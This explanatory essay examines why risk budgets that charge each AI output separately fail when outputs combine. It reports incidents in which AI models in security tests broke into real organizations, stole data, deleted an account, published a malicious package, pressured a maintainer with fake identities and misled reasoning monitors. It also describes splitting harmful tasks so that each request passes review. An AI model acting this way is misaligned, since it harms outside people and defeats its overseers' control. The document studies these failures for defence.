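A risk certificate is valid only if it takes into account what other agents have already produced. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe a case in which two AIs ignore each other by design. Their aim is to make a powerful AI safe without having to list everything it must not do. The AI maximizes

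U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. The comparison is with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. One proposed version of R tracks billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizes the AI for shifting their probabilities.

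A low-impact AI may have too little impact to be useful. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. Saving the planet is an enormous change, so the penalty would stop the AI from aiming the laser. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, Alice and Bob.

1. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate, and its penalty counts only worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses, so outputting the right x changes almost nothing.
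2. Bob's task is to output the correct y-coordinate, and its penalty counts only worlds in which Alice is off.
3. In reality both are on. The laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

The penalty still rules out other large effects. If Alice escaped from its computer and took over the world, the effect would be large even with Bob off.

Armstrong himself objects that Alice could make a robot that outputs the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on. Alice's penalty ignores worlds in which Bob is on, so it doesn't limit what the robot does in them. Armstrong and Levinstein give the extreme example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. This rule looks contrived, but they know of no easy way to separate contrived rules from natural ones. The scheme also fails if the AIs can move around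 and see each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption that it could see was false.

### Charging for each coordinate

The large effect in this story is good, but the arithmetic would be the same if the coordinates pointed the laser at a city. Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible values, only one pair hits the target, and any missing coordinate is replaced by a random guess.

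| Correct outputs | Chance of a hit | Information about the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 bits |
| x only | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| y only | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| x and y | 1 | about 20 bits |

A ledger that records the effect each output would have alone shows about 0.001 for x and 0.001 for y, or 0.002 in total. Together, the two outputs raise the chance of a hit from almost 0 to 1, which is about 500 times as much. The ledger records each output's effect as if the other output did not exist, which is the same assumption that lets Alice and Bob cooperate.

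Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the danger that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' outputs, and call this a patch rather than a general solution. It might stop AIs from deliberately dividing up a harmful plan. But the laser fires even though Alice and Bob are already indifferent to each other's outputs.

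### A yes-or-no secret

The table suggests budgeting bits of information instead. The two coordinates carry 10 bits each and 20 bits together, so their information is additive even though their effect is not. However, information is not always additive either.

Let S be the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose both are equally likely. Let K be a random bit, like the result of a coin toss. The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. One agent outputs S ⊕ K and another outputs K. There are four equally likely cases.

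| S | K | Output one: S ⊕ K | Output two: K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The information that an output carries about S is the uncertainty about S before seeing the output minus the uncertainty afterwards. If the chance that S is 1 is p, the uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is ½ and 0 bits when S is certain. Before any output, then, the uncertainty is 1 bit.

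- If output one is 0, either S and K are both 0 or they are both 1. These cases are equally likely, so p is still ½ and the uncertainty is still 1 bit. The same is true if output one is 1. Output one therefore carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
- Output two is a coin toss that has nothing to do with S, so it also carries 0 bits.
- Anyone with both outputs can combine them by exclusive-or to recover S, because S ⊕ K ⊕ K = S. No uncertainty is left, so the pair carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

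This is the key-halves example reduced to a single bit. Deducting a small amount from the budget for each output would not help much. If the coin were biased so that K was 1 in 60% of cases, output one would carry about 0.03 bits and output two would still carry none. Adding these would give about a thirtieth of the real leak.

As with the key halves, if the gatekeeper knows how the outputs are related, it can get the right total by counting what each output adds to the earlier ones. For information, this follows from a chain rule, under which a pair of outputs reveals what the first reveals plus what the second adds to it.

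Checking every pair of outputs would catch this leak, but not one that needs three outputs. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives the example of an answer that is the exclusive-or of three random bits. Any two bits carry no information about the answer, but all three determine it. A gatekeeper with 30 outputs could check all 435 pairs, but there are over a billion possible combinations of any size. Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests can therefore defeat a review that considers each request separately.

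### Rules that need every input

A gatekeeper does not need to compare every combination if it knows which ones matter. Spera's proof that two safe sets can have an unsafe union uses a hypergraph, which represents these combinations as rules. Each node is an ability, and each rule has a set of inputs and a set of results that are added only when all the inputs are present. Starting from the system's abilities, a program applies every rule it can, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set, called the closure, contains everything the system can reach.

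Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. Understanding the request lets it search for flights, search for hotels and check visa rules. Comparing prices requires the flight search, the hotel search and the customer's profile, and the bookings require a price comparison. A system that starts with only the ability to understand requests reaches 4 of the model's 12 abilities, one that starts with only the ability to read profiles reaches 1, and one that starts with both reaches all 12.

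The proof needs three nodes, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden result f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The closure of both abilities together contains f, but the closure of either one alone does not. This could not happen if every rule had a single input, because one of the two systems could then reach alone any result they could reach together. Linear and affine types do not prevent this combination, since the system uses u₁ and u₂ only once each.

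The model also lets a designer check combinations of agents by first listing the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets of abilities that become safe if any one ability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled abilities include one of these sets. Suppose the only minimal unsafe sets are {a, b} and {c, d, e}. An agent with a and c can then safely work with an agent that has d, but not with one that has b. Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is hard in general, but the designer can do it in advance. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that the model is equivalent to a simple language for database rules, so existing database methods can update the results when abilities change.

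If nobody has added the rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, the program will report that the combination is safe. The rules are also all-or-nothing, so they can't represent the 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the asteroid with one coordinate. Spera leaves probabilistic rules for future work.

Spera claims that the application to AI agents is new, but not the mathematics. Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses, and the result that Spera uses to compute closures dates from 1976. Spera works for a company called Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. This commercial interest is a reason for care with the empirical claims, but anyone can check the three-node proof.

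Another of the paper's theorems wrongly states that abilities have diminishing returns, meaning that an ability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the three-node example, u₂ adds only 1 node to the closure on its own, but adding it after u₁ increases the closure from 1 node to 3, because f appears as well. The Paris example also contradicts the theorem, since the customer's profile adds 1 ability alone and 8 once the assistant can understand requests.

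The error matters because Spera uses the theorem to guarantee that always adding the ability with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Suppose an agent can add two abilities. One pair unlocks 100 others, but only when both are added. Two other abilities unlock one each. Picking the largest immediate gain twice gives 4 abilities in total, while the better pair gives 102. A designer who set charges by immediate gain would likewise charge too little for the dangerous pair.

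The same example also contradicts a lemma behind Spera's proposed safety audit. Under this lemma, any ability an agent can safely add must be the last missing input of some rule. An agent that starts with nothing can safely add u₁, but the example's only rule would still be missing u₂. The proof that safe sets can have an unsafe union does not rely on either result.

Spera's figure of 42.6% comes from 900 records of AI systems using several tools.

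| Source of records | Records | With a joint dependency |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 47.4% |
| TaskBench DAG | 400 | 36.5% |
| Both | 900 | 42.6% |

A joint dependency is a step that needs at least two earlier results together. TaskBench's own labels identify these steps. For ToolBench, Spera used an automatic rule, and two people who labeled a tenth of the records agreed well with each other (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Spera grants that the rule might still count too many or too few. Spera announces tests on four benchmarks but reports results for only these two. The records don't show how much a system gains by combining abilities.

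### When teams of agents do better

Experiments on agent teams measure that gain more directly. They matter for budgets because a designer might test what a single agent can do with the full compute budget and treat that as the limit for any team. The limit holds only if teams never do better than a single agent with the same compute. Many reports of successful teams don't show whether this is true, because the teams used more compute.

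In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models and matching the maximum number of steps. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's average success rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
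| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the planning game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. Teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, then spent much of their budget on messages. The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reflects this finding.

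Kim and colleagues matched compute only approximately. By one of their measures, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents, so extra compute may explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis.

Most stricter comparisons favor single agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average when the single agent could also make several attempts or had a matched budget. With matched budgets alone, the gap was 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so the sample isn't representative. But *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) found a similar pattern on ten benchmarks: five of six team designs scored 2.6 to 11.3 points below a single agent and cost more. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent, even with two to three times as much compute.

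*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) offers an explanation. A message between agents summarizes what the sender knows, and a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. A single agent that reads all the material therefore has at least as much information as a team does. This assumes that the agent makes full use of the material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when it does not.

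Anchan and Sen (2026) model that exception in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A single agent makes more mistakes as its text grows longer. Splitting the work gives each agent a fresh start, but something is lost at every handoff. In their example, an agent checks a ledger of transactions and must get each one right. With illustrative error rates and the same thinking budget for each transaction, the chances of getting the whole ledger right are as follows:

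| Transactions | One agent | Split among several agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 94% (two each) |
| 20 | 57% | 71% (five each) |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% (five each) |

On a real version of the task, Anchan and Sen measured the two kinds of loss and predicted that splitting would start to perform better at about 10 transactions. The split system did perform better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the three lengths they tested.

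Teams could also gain when each agent starts with different evidence, as in the exclusive-or example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions with four possible answers. All five agents saw four clues that pointed to a wrong answer. Another six clues pointed to the right answer, but each agent saw only two of them.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
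| One agent with all the clues | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Five agents in discussion | 18.2% |
| Voting without discussion, at similar cost | 1.0% |

Discussion did much better than voting but worse than guessing. The team mostly failed to share its clues. All five agents mentioned all their private clues on only 6% of the questions. A designer who wants to limit leaks can't rely on this failure, because one reader who collected all the clues would usually find the answer.

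The closest test of superadditivity compares communicating agents with the same number of agents working separately. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder for their findings. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of communicating agents solved as many as a group four times its size working separately. The team also reliably solved one task that no single agent could. In another test, four communicating agents wrote a program to recognize handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately. Park and colleagues caution that separate agents may do better when compute is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

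Communication can also make outcomes worse when agents have different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which people shared something, such as a compute budget or a group food order. Groups did worse in all four when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

A designer therefore can't assume that combining agents multiplies their abilities, but the average of −0.3% is also a poor guide for a safety budget. A cap based on single-agent tests has to hold for the best team someone could assemble, and one team in that average gained 80.8%. Such a gain is hard to predict. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement of agents in 87% of new cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

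## Census tables: harmless disclosures that identify people together

Secrets are rarely split on purpose, but ordinary statistics can unintentionally combine to reveal what people said in confidence. The US census is the best-documented example. The Census Bureau promises to keep each household's answers confidential and publishes totals, such as the number of women aged 30 to 34 on a block. For 2010, it released only a sample of individual records, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. But because it assumed that totals reveal less than records, it published tables for single blocks, some with one resident.

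Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the records from the tables. All of them worked for the Bureau or its contractors during the research.

### How totals determine records

The simplest case in the paper is a block in South Dakota with one resident. One table shows that the resident is White, another that the block's White population is one man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives a full description of him that no single table contains.

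When a block has more residents, each total rules out some of the possible sets of records. Suppose a block has four residents: a woman and a man aged 30 to 34, and a woman and a man aged 70 to 74. Three are White and one is Black.

| Tables published | Who the Black resident could be |
|---|---|
| Sex by age, and race | Any of the four |
| The same, plus race by age | The woman or the man aged 70 to 74 |
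| The same, plus race by sex instead | Either of the two men |
| All of them | The man aged 70 to 74 |

A computer can do the same for the whole country by treating every total as an equation and searching for records that satisfy them all. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct records of each person's block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Only one set of records fitted the tables for 70% of inhabited blocks, which were home to 97 million people. Anyone can confirm this from public data, so an attacker would know which blocks these were.

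Each extra table made the solution more certain. With 32 of the tables, the blocks with an exact solution contained 83 million people. Two more tables, which counted people only by race, added another 14 million.

The rebuilt records differed somewhat from the original answers because the Bureau had swapped some households between locations before making the tables. When Abowd and colleagues compared the two, 92% of the rebuilt records matched by age group and 47% by exact age.

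### Names, and the role of chance

The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, an attacker needs an outside file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker can then look up each person's race and ethnicity in the matching record. Abowd and colleagues matched 166 million people using commercial files from around 2010, and 68 million of those matches (41%) were correct. They also imitated a well-informed attacker by using accurate details from the census itself. This time they matched 268 million people, and 78% of the matches were correct.

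Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) had argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that results like these are mostly luck. They responded to an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched a real person on the same block, including exact age. In their simulation, a random age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure.

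They also argued that an intruder could not tell which matches were true. The history *It's None of Their Damn Business* adds that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well overall. With the commercial files, always guessing the most common race and ethnicity did better than their own attack, at 46%. They object that the simulation let several random records match the same real person, but their main reply is that the tables breach confidentiality when they allow an inference that would fail without the person's own answers. This standard excludes cases like Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are White and anyone can guess a resident's race with that much confidence, even if the resident never answered the census.

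They therefore looked at people who were the only person of their sex and age group on their block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. They counted only blocks with an exact solution. The table shows how often each method was right, given accurate outside data.

| Method | Everyone matched | People who differ from their neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
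| Guess the block's most common group | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's groups | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The last column's group had 3.4 million people, and the attack found a match for 2.4 million of them. Chance can't explain the difference between 95% and 20%, so the reply holds for these people, although they are less than 1% of the population.

Ruggles and Van Riper disagree with Abowd and colleagues less about the reconstruction than about its danger. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves write that anyone can rearrange one of the main tables into nearly perfect individual records if ages stay in groups. The danger depends on the outside data. With commercial files, the attack was right about 95% of the time among people whom the files placed on the correct block. But only 37% of the commercial records matched the census on person, block, sex and age group, and an attacker would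 have trouble telling which ones. Ruggles and Van Riper also consider census answers not very sensitive. Abowd and colleagues respond that other tables could reveal an adopted child or a same-sex marriage, but they did not test this.

### A privacy budget that adds up

For 2020, the Bureau added random noise to its tables using differential privacy, which comes with a budget for privacy loss. A release has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for any two censuses that differ only in one person's answers, every possible published result is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, explains that this usually means limiting how much one person can affect a statistic, then adding noise scaled to that limit. If one person can change a count by at most 1, noise with an average size of 1/ε is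 enough.

Suppose the Bureau makes a second release with its own noise. The probabilities of the two results multiply, so the pair is at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

times as likely under one census as under the other. The losses add, and a ledger can keep a running total.

A release with a loss of 0.69 can at most double an attacker's odds. An attacker who starts with even odds between two possible answers can reach at most 2 to 1 (67% confidence) after one such release and 8 to 1 (89%) after three. The losses add up, although the gains in confidence don't, so a cap on total loss limits how confident the attacker can become. The Bureau's system used a variant of this measure that adds up in the same way.

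This budget works because it limits a defined quantity, the effect of one person's answers on what the public sees. The limit covers the worst case, so it holds for every possible result, whatever else the attacker knows. Worst-case charges were too high to be useful for shares of a split secret. Here, noise makes the worst case for each release small, so the Bureau can publish many tables before the budget runs out.

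The noise also has to be fresh for each release, because two outputs that share a random bit can each have a privacy loss of zero and still reveal a secret together, as in the exclusive-or example. Finally, one publisher has to control every release. If another agency published exact tables from the same answers, the Bureau's ledger would not include them. The budget also does not cover the figures the Bureau left exact, such as state populations.

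Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data and repeated their attack. For people who differed from their neighbors, the attack's accuracy fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing each answer in proportion to how common it is. Swapping the records of half of all housing units only reduced accuracy to 78%. Withholding risky figures under the 1980 rules would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts.

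The budget doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from general patterns. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken (2025)* points out that differential privacy does not control the absolute success rate of a reconstruction. A stranger could still guess the race of most people in Lincoln County. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data useful, not because they gave a very strong mathematical guarantee.

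The Bureau can no longer use this remedy for new products, because the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June, bans adding noise to any Bureau statistics. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the figures less accurate and less trusted. The published 2020 data will not change, but new products will rely on broader categories and, as a last resort, on withholding figures. Desfontaines expects these products to be either much less useful or very unsafe. Neither method has a privacy loss that a ledger could add up across tables. The 2010 tables already used broad categories for age, grouping most ages into ranges.

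### Scattered posts and language models

People who write online under a pseudonym have no such budget. They post exact facts on sites with different owners over many years, and nobody tracks how much they have disclosed in total. Each fact may be harmless, but a few together can identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an older finding that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans.

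Researchers tested whether AI agents could identify people from their online posts. One test used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an agent with web access correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

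These people were probably easier to identify than most, since they had not tried to hide. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. Out of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent correctly identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge for themselves which answers were correct.

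Success varied even more in larger tests, where the researchers set the system to answer only when it was likely to be right 99% of the time. It linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. It matched only 2.8% of people across different film discussion groups on Reddit.

Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the effort of searching. That alone is a problem for a ledger, because a post from 2015 may have deserved a charge near zero when an investigator would have needed hours to use it. A better model can make the same post dangerous, and the person who wrote it can't undo the disclosure. The Bureau's worst-case limit avoids this problem because it also holds against attackers with better software.

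### A private read and a later message

An AI agent's owner can record everything the agent does, which makes a ledger easier to keep, but the ledger has to measure the right thing. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Reading the certificate does no harm by itself, and the private information leaks only when the agent sends the email.

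A designer who measures the share of harmful steps can miss how often tasks end in a leak. If an agent takes 40 steps in each task and 20% of tasks end in a leak, only 0.5% of its steps are harmful, counting one harmful step per leak.

Yu and colleagues found this pattern in a public test that plants malicious instructions in what the agent reads, using 984 recorded tasks for each of two models. They adjusted a gatekeeper so that it kept the rate of harmful steps below a limit. But in three of the four settings they highlight, harm still occurred in 13.3% or 22.5% of tasks, the same as with no gatekeeper.

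Their alternative, the conformal agent risk budget, limits the share of tasks in which harm occurs.

1. The gatekeeper gives each proposed action a risk score and stops the agent if the score is above a threshold.
2. The designer replays n recorded tasks at many possible thresholds and counts the number h in which harm occurs before the agent stops.
3. The designer picks the highest threshold at which (h + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the permitted risk.

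With 492 recorded tasks and a permitted risk of 5%, harm may occur in at most 23 of them. The chance of harm in a new task is then at most 5% on average, if new tasks come from the same mix as the recorded ones and the ledger detects every harm. As with Wang's certificates, an attacker who changes tactics could invalidate the result, and rare harms require a lot of data. A designer who permits a risk of one in a million would need 999,999 recorded tasks.

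Unlike the privacy budget, this one never runs out, so at a 5% risk of harm per task, a thousand tasks could include 50 that cause harm. Harm is also recorded separately for each task, so an agent that emailed one half of a key in one task and the other half in another might have no harm recorded for either.

The gatekeeper also needs information about where the data came from. If it can't distinguish a leak from an ordinary email, it has to treat them the same way. Yu and colleagues show that if 20% of tasks would leak and the permitted risk is 5%, such a gatekeeper has to block at least 75% of the harmless emails too. In tests they constructed, a version that traced each message back to any private source stopped every leak without blocking harmless work. When they removed both the records of where data came from and the exact text of the messages, leaks were as common as without a gatekeeper.

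Some chains pass through several companies, so no single ledger could contain them. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, define a compositional privacy harm by three conditions: each step is individually lawful, the harm requires every step, and the chain as a whole breaks the norms under which the person shared the information. Their hypothetical example is a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets people withhold a past diagnosis from insurers.

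A cancer survivor tells a chatbot about a fear that the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot uses its memory of that conversation to help with an insurance form. Its answers never mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot or the conversation, then rates the applicant as a higher risk. The chatbot company doesn't see the rating.

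### Caps on queries, money and files

A cap on queries is reliable only under conditions like the Bureau's. Suppose a company lets an agent ask for total salaries but not for any one person's pay. The agent can ask for a department's total with and without a certain employee, then subtract to find that employee's salary, which neither answer reveals alone. A limit of one query per agent would prevent this, unless a second agent asked the other question. If the company added fresh noise to every answer, so that each had a privacy loss of at most ε, a cap of n queries shared by all agents would limit the total loss to n × ε.

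A spending cap can limit how many people an agent identifies. At $1.50 per correct identification, $100 would pay for about 67, though that number would rise as models became cheaper. But the cap does little to protect any particular person, since identifying the whistleblower behind an account might cost the same few dollars as identifying someone who posts about films.

Counting files has the same weakness, since one file may hold a lunch menu and another a million medical records. An agent could also read a thousand private files without doing harm, as long as nothing left the company. In Yu and colleagues' example, the agent could still have leaked the certificate under a cap of one file. Denying it permission to email outsiders would have prevented the leak, however many files it had read.

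## Claude models in real outside systems: limits on access

Denying an agent a permission is simpler than giving it a budget, because the agent either can email outsiders or can't. But it can be less dependable than it sounds. In several security tests in 2026, the testers were wrong about what their agents could reach.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during capture-the-flag tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

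Every prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left connections open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew about them. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions.

| Model | Route to the internet | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A direct connection | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Took login details and user data, and deleted a user's account |
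| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details it found during the exercise | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software | 15 outside systems ran the package, and the model entered one security firm's database |
| An internal research model | Through the target machines | Broke into an unrelated company after its own target shut down | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control program |
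| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same route as the research model | Broke into an outsider's machine after failing to quit the task | Took login details, changed settings and read one person's private information |

The harm could have been much worse. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. But the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins.

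These runs had resource limits, with mixed results. The early Opus 4.6 exhausted its token budget only after the break-in. Mythos 5's session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package, so the time limit may have prevented further harm. For the research model, a time limit helped cause the harm. The exercise shut down the target machine after 24 hours, and the model then searched for it on the internet.

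The early Opus 4.6 also lacked a permission that would have made it safer. It tried to abandon its task eight times, but another misconfiguration stopped it. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering its target was gone.

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup, because the models seemed to believe everything they reached was simulated. In its September assessment, it was harsher on the models. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from its run one piece at a time, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also faults the models for recklessness. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises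 had been offline as intended.

### A test with internet access on purpose

In July, AISI ran cybersecurity tests in which it gave agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

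In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals prevented it.

One agent also left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The runs were supposed to be independent, so keeping a separate ledger for each would have missed this, just as it would miss two runs each getting half of a key.

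Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A tester therefore can't rely on a model to stop, even when it can identify its targets as real. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

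### Programs that cannot express a network call

A type checker can enforce some limits on access. In most programming languages, any code can open a network connection by calling a standard function. *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scala-based harness in which code needs a permission to use the network. The permission is a value in the program, and if the harness doesn't supply it, the compiler rejects any network call the agent writes.

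An agent might try to get around this by hiding a permission inside a function and passing the function to other code. Scala's types prevent this by listing the permissions that each function holds. If `net` is the permission to use the network, a function of type

`String ->{net} Unit`

takes some text, returns nothing useful and may use the network along the way. A function of type `String -> Int` takes text, returns a whole number and holds no permissions.

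Suppose an agent must count the names in a confidential file and also has the `net` permission for another part of its job. The harness can require that any function applied to the file hold no permissions. A function that only counts the names passes, but the compiler rejects one that also emails them to somebody, because its type includes `net`. Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write code under these rules with no significant loss in performance, and that the types reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects.

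These types control which resources a program can use, but not how much of each it can use. A designer could add a limit by making the permission affine, which would turn access into a budget of one call.

Withholding a permission is more reliable than giving the model an instruction. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

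The compiler also does not use the model's explanations, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that its targets were simulated.

### When the real network differs from the plan

The compiler proves that a program uses only the permissions it holds. To conclude that the program can't reach the internet, the tester also has to know what each permission lets it reach. Similarly, the ledger in Khan's spending cap limits the real bill only if the cost estimates are high enough.

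If the agents in Anthropic's tests had worked in a typed language, with permission to connect only to the target machine, the result would have depended on how each agent got out of the test environment.

- Opus 4.7 had a direct connection to the internet. The types could have stopped it, because permission to contact the target would not have covered the real company's website.
- The research model reached the internet through its targets. Its programs could have passed every check, since they needed to contact only machines that the plan allowed.
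- Mythos 5 used login details that it found during the exercise. To a type checker, a password is ordinary text, so the types wouldn't show that this one opened a route to the internet.

Even Opus 4.7 might have avoided the checks, because a hacking exercise can involve running code on other machines without passing it through the compiler. In all these cases, a proof that the agent couldn't reach the internet would have been correct only for the planned network, which differed from the real one.

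Isolation can also fail without any misconfiguration. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In AISI's test, by contrast, the agents were meant to have internet access, so the type checker would have approved their network calls. They needed a narrower permission, perhaps one that allowed only downloads from approved sites. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests.

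### How much harm one call can do

If the permissions match the real network, a designer could try to budget access by limiting the number of calls. Let n be the number of calls allowed, and let m be the worst-case charge for a call, meaning the most harm that any permitted call could add. Then

total harm ≤ n × m.

The budget sets n, but m depends on what the permission allows.

Opus 4.7's deletion of a user's account shows that harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of actions. The model took over 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found a real company. Within about 100 more, it had downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted the account. By the model's count, the company's application had 433 users. An agent with access to a database of that size could expose every user's data within a budget of five calls.

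| Permission | Most accounts one call can delete | Most accounts five calls can delete |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one named account | 1 | 5 |
| Run any database command | 433 | 433 |

Halving the call budget roughly halves the worst-case harm under the narrow permission, but under the broad one a single call can cause the worst case, so only a budget of zero would help.

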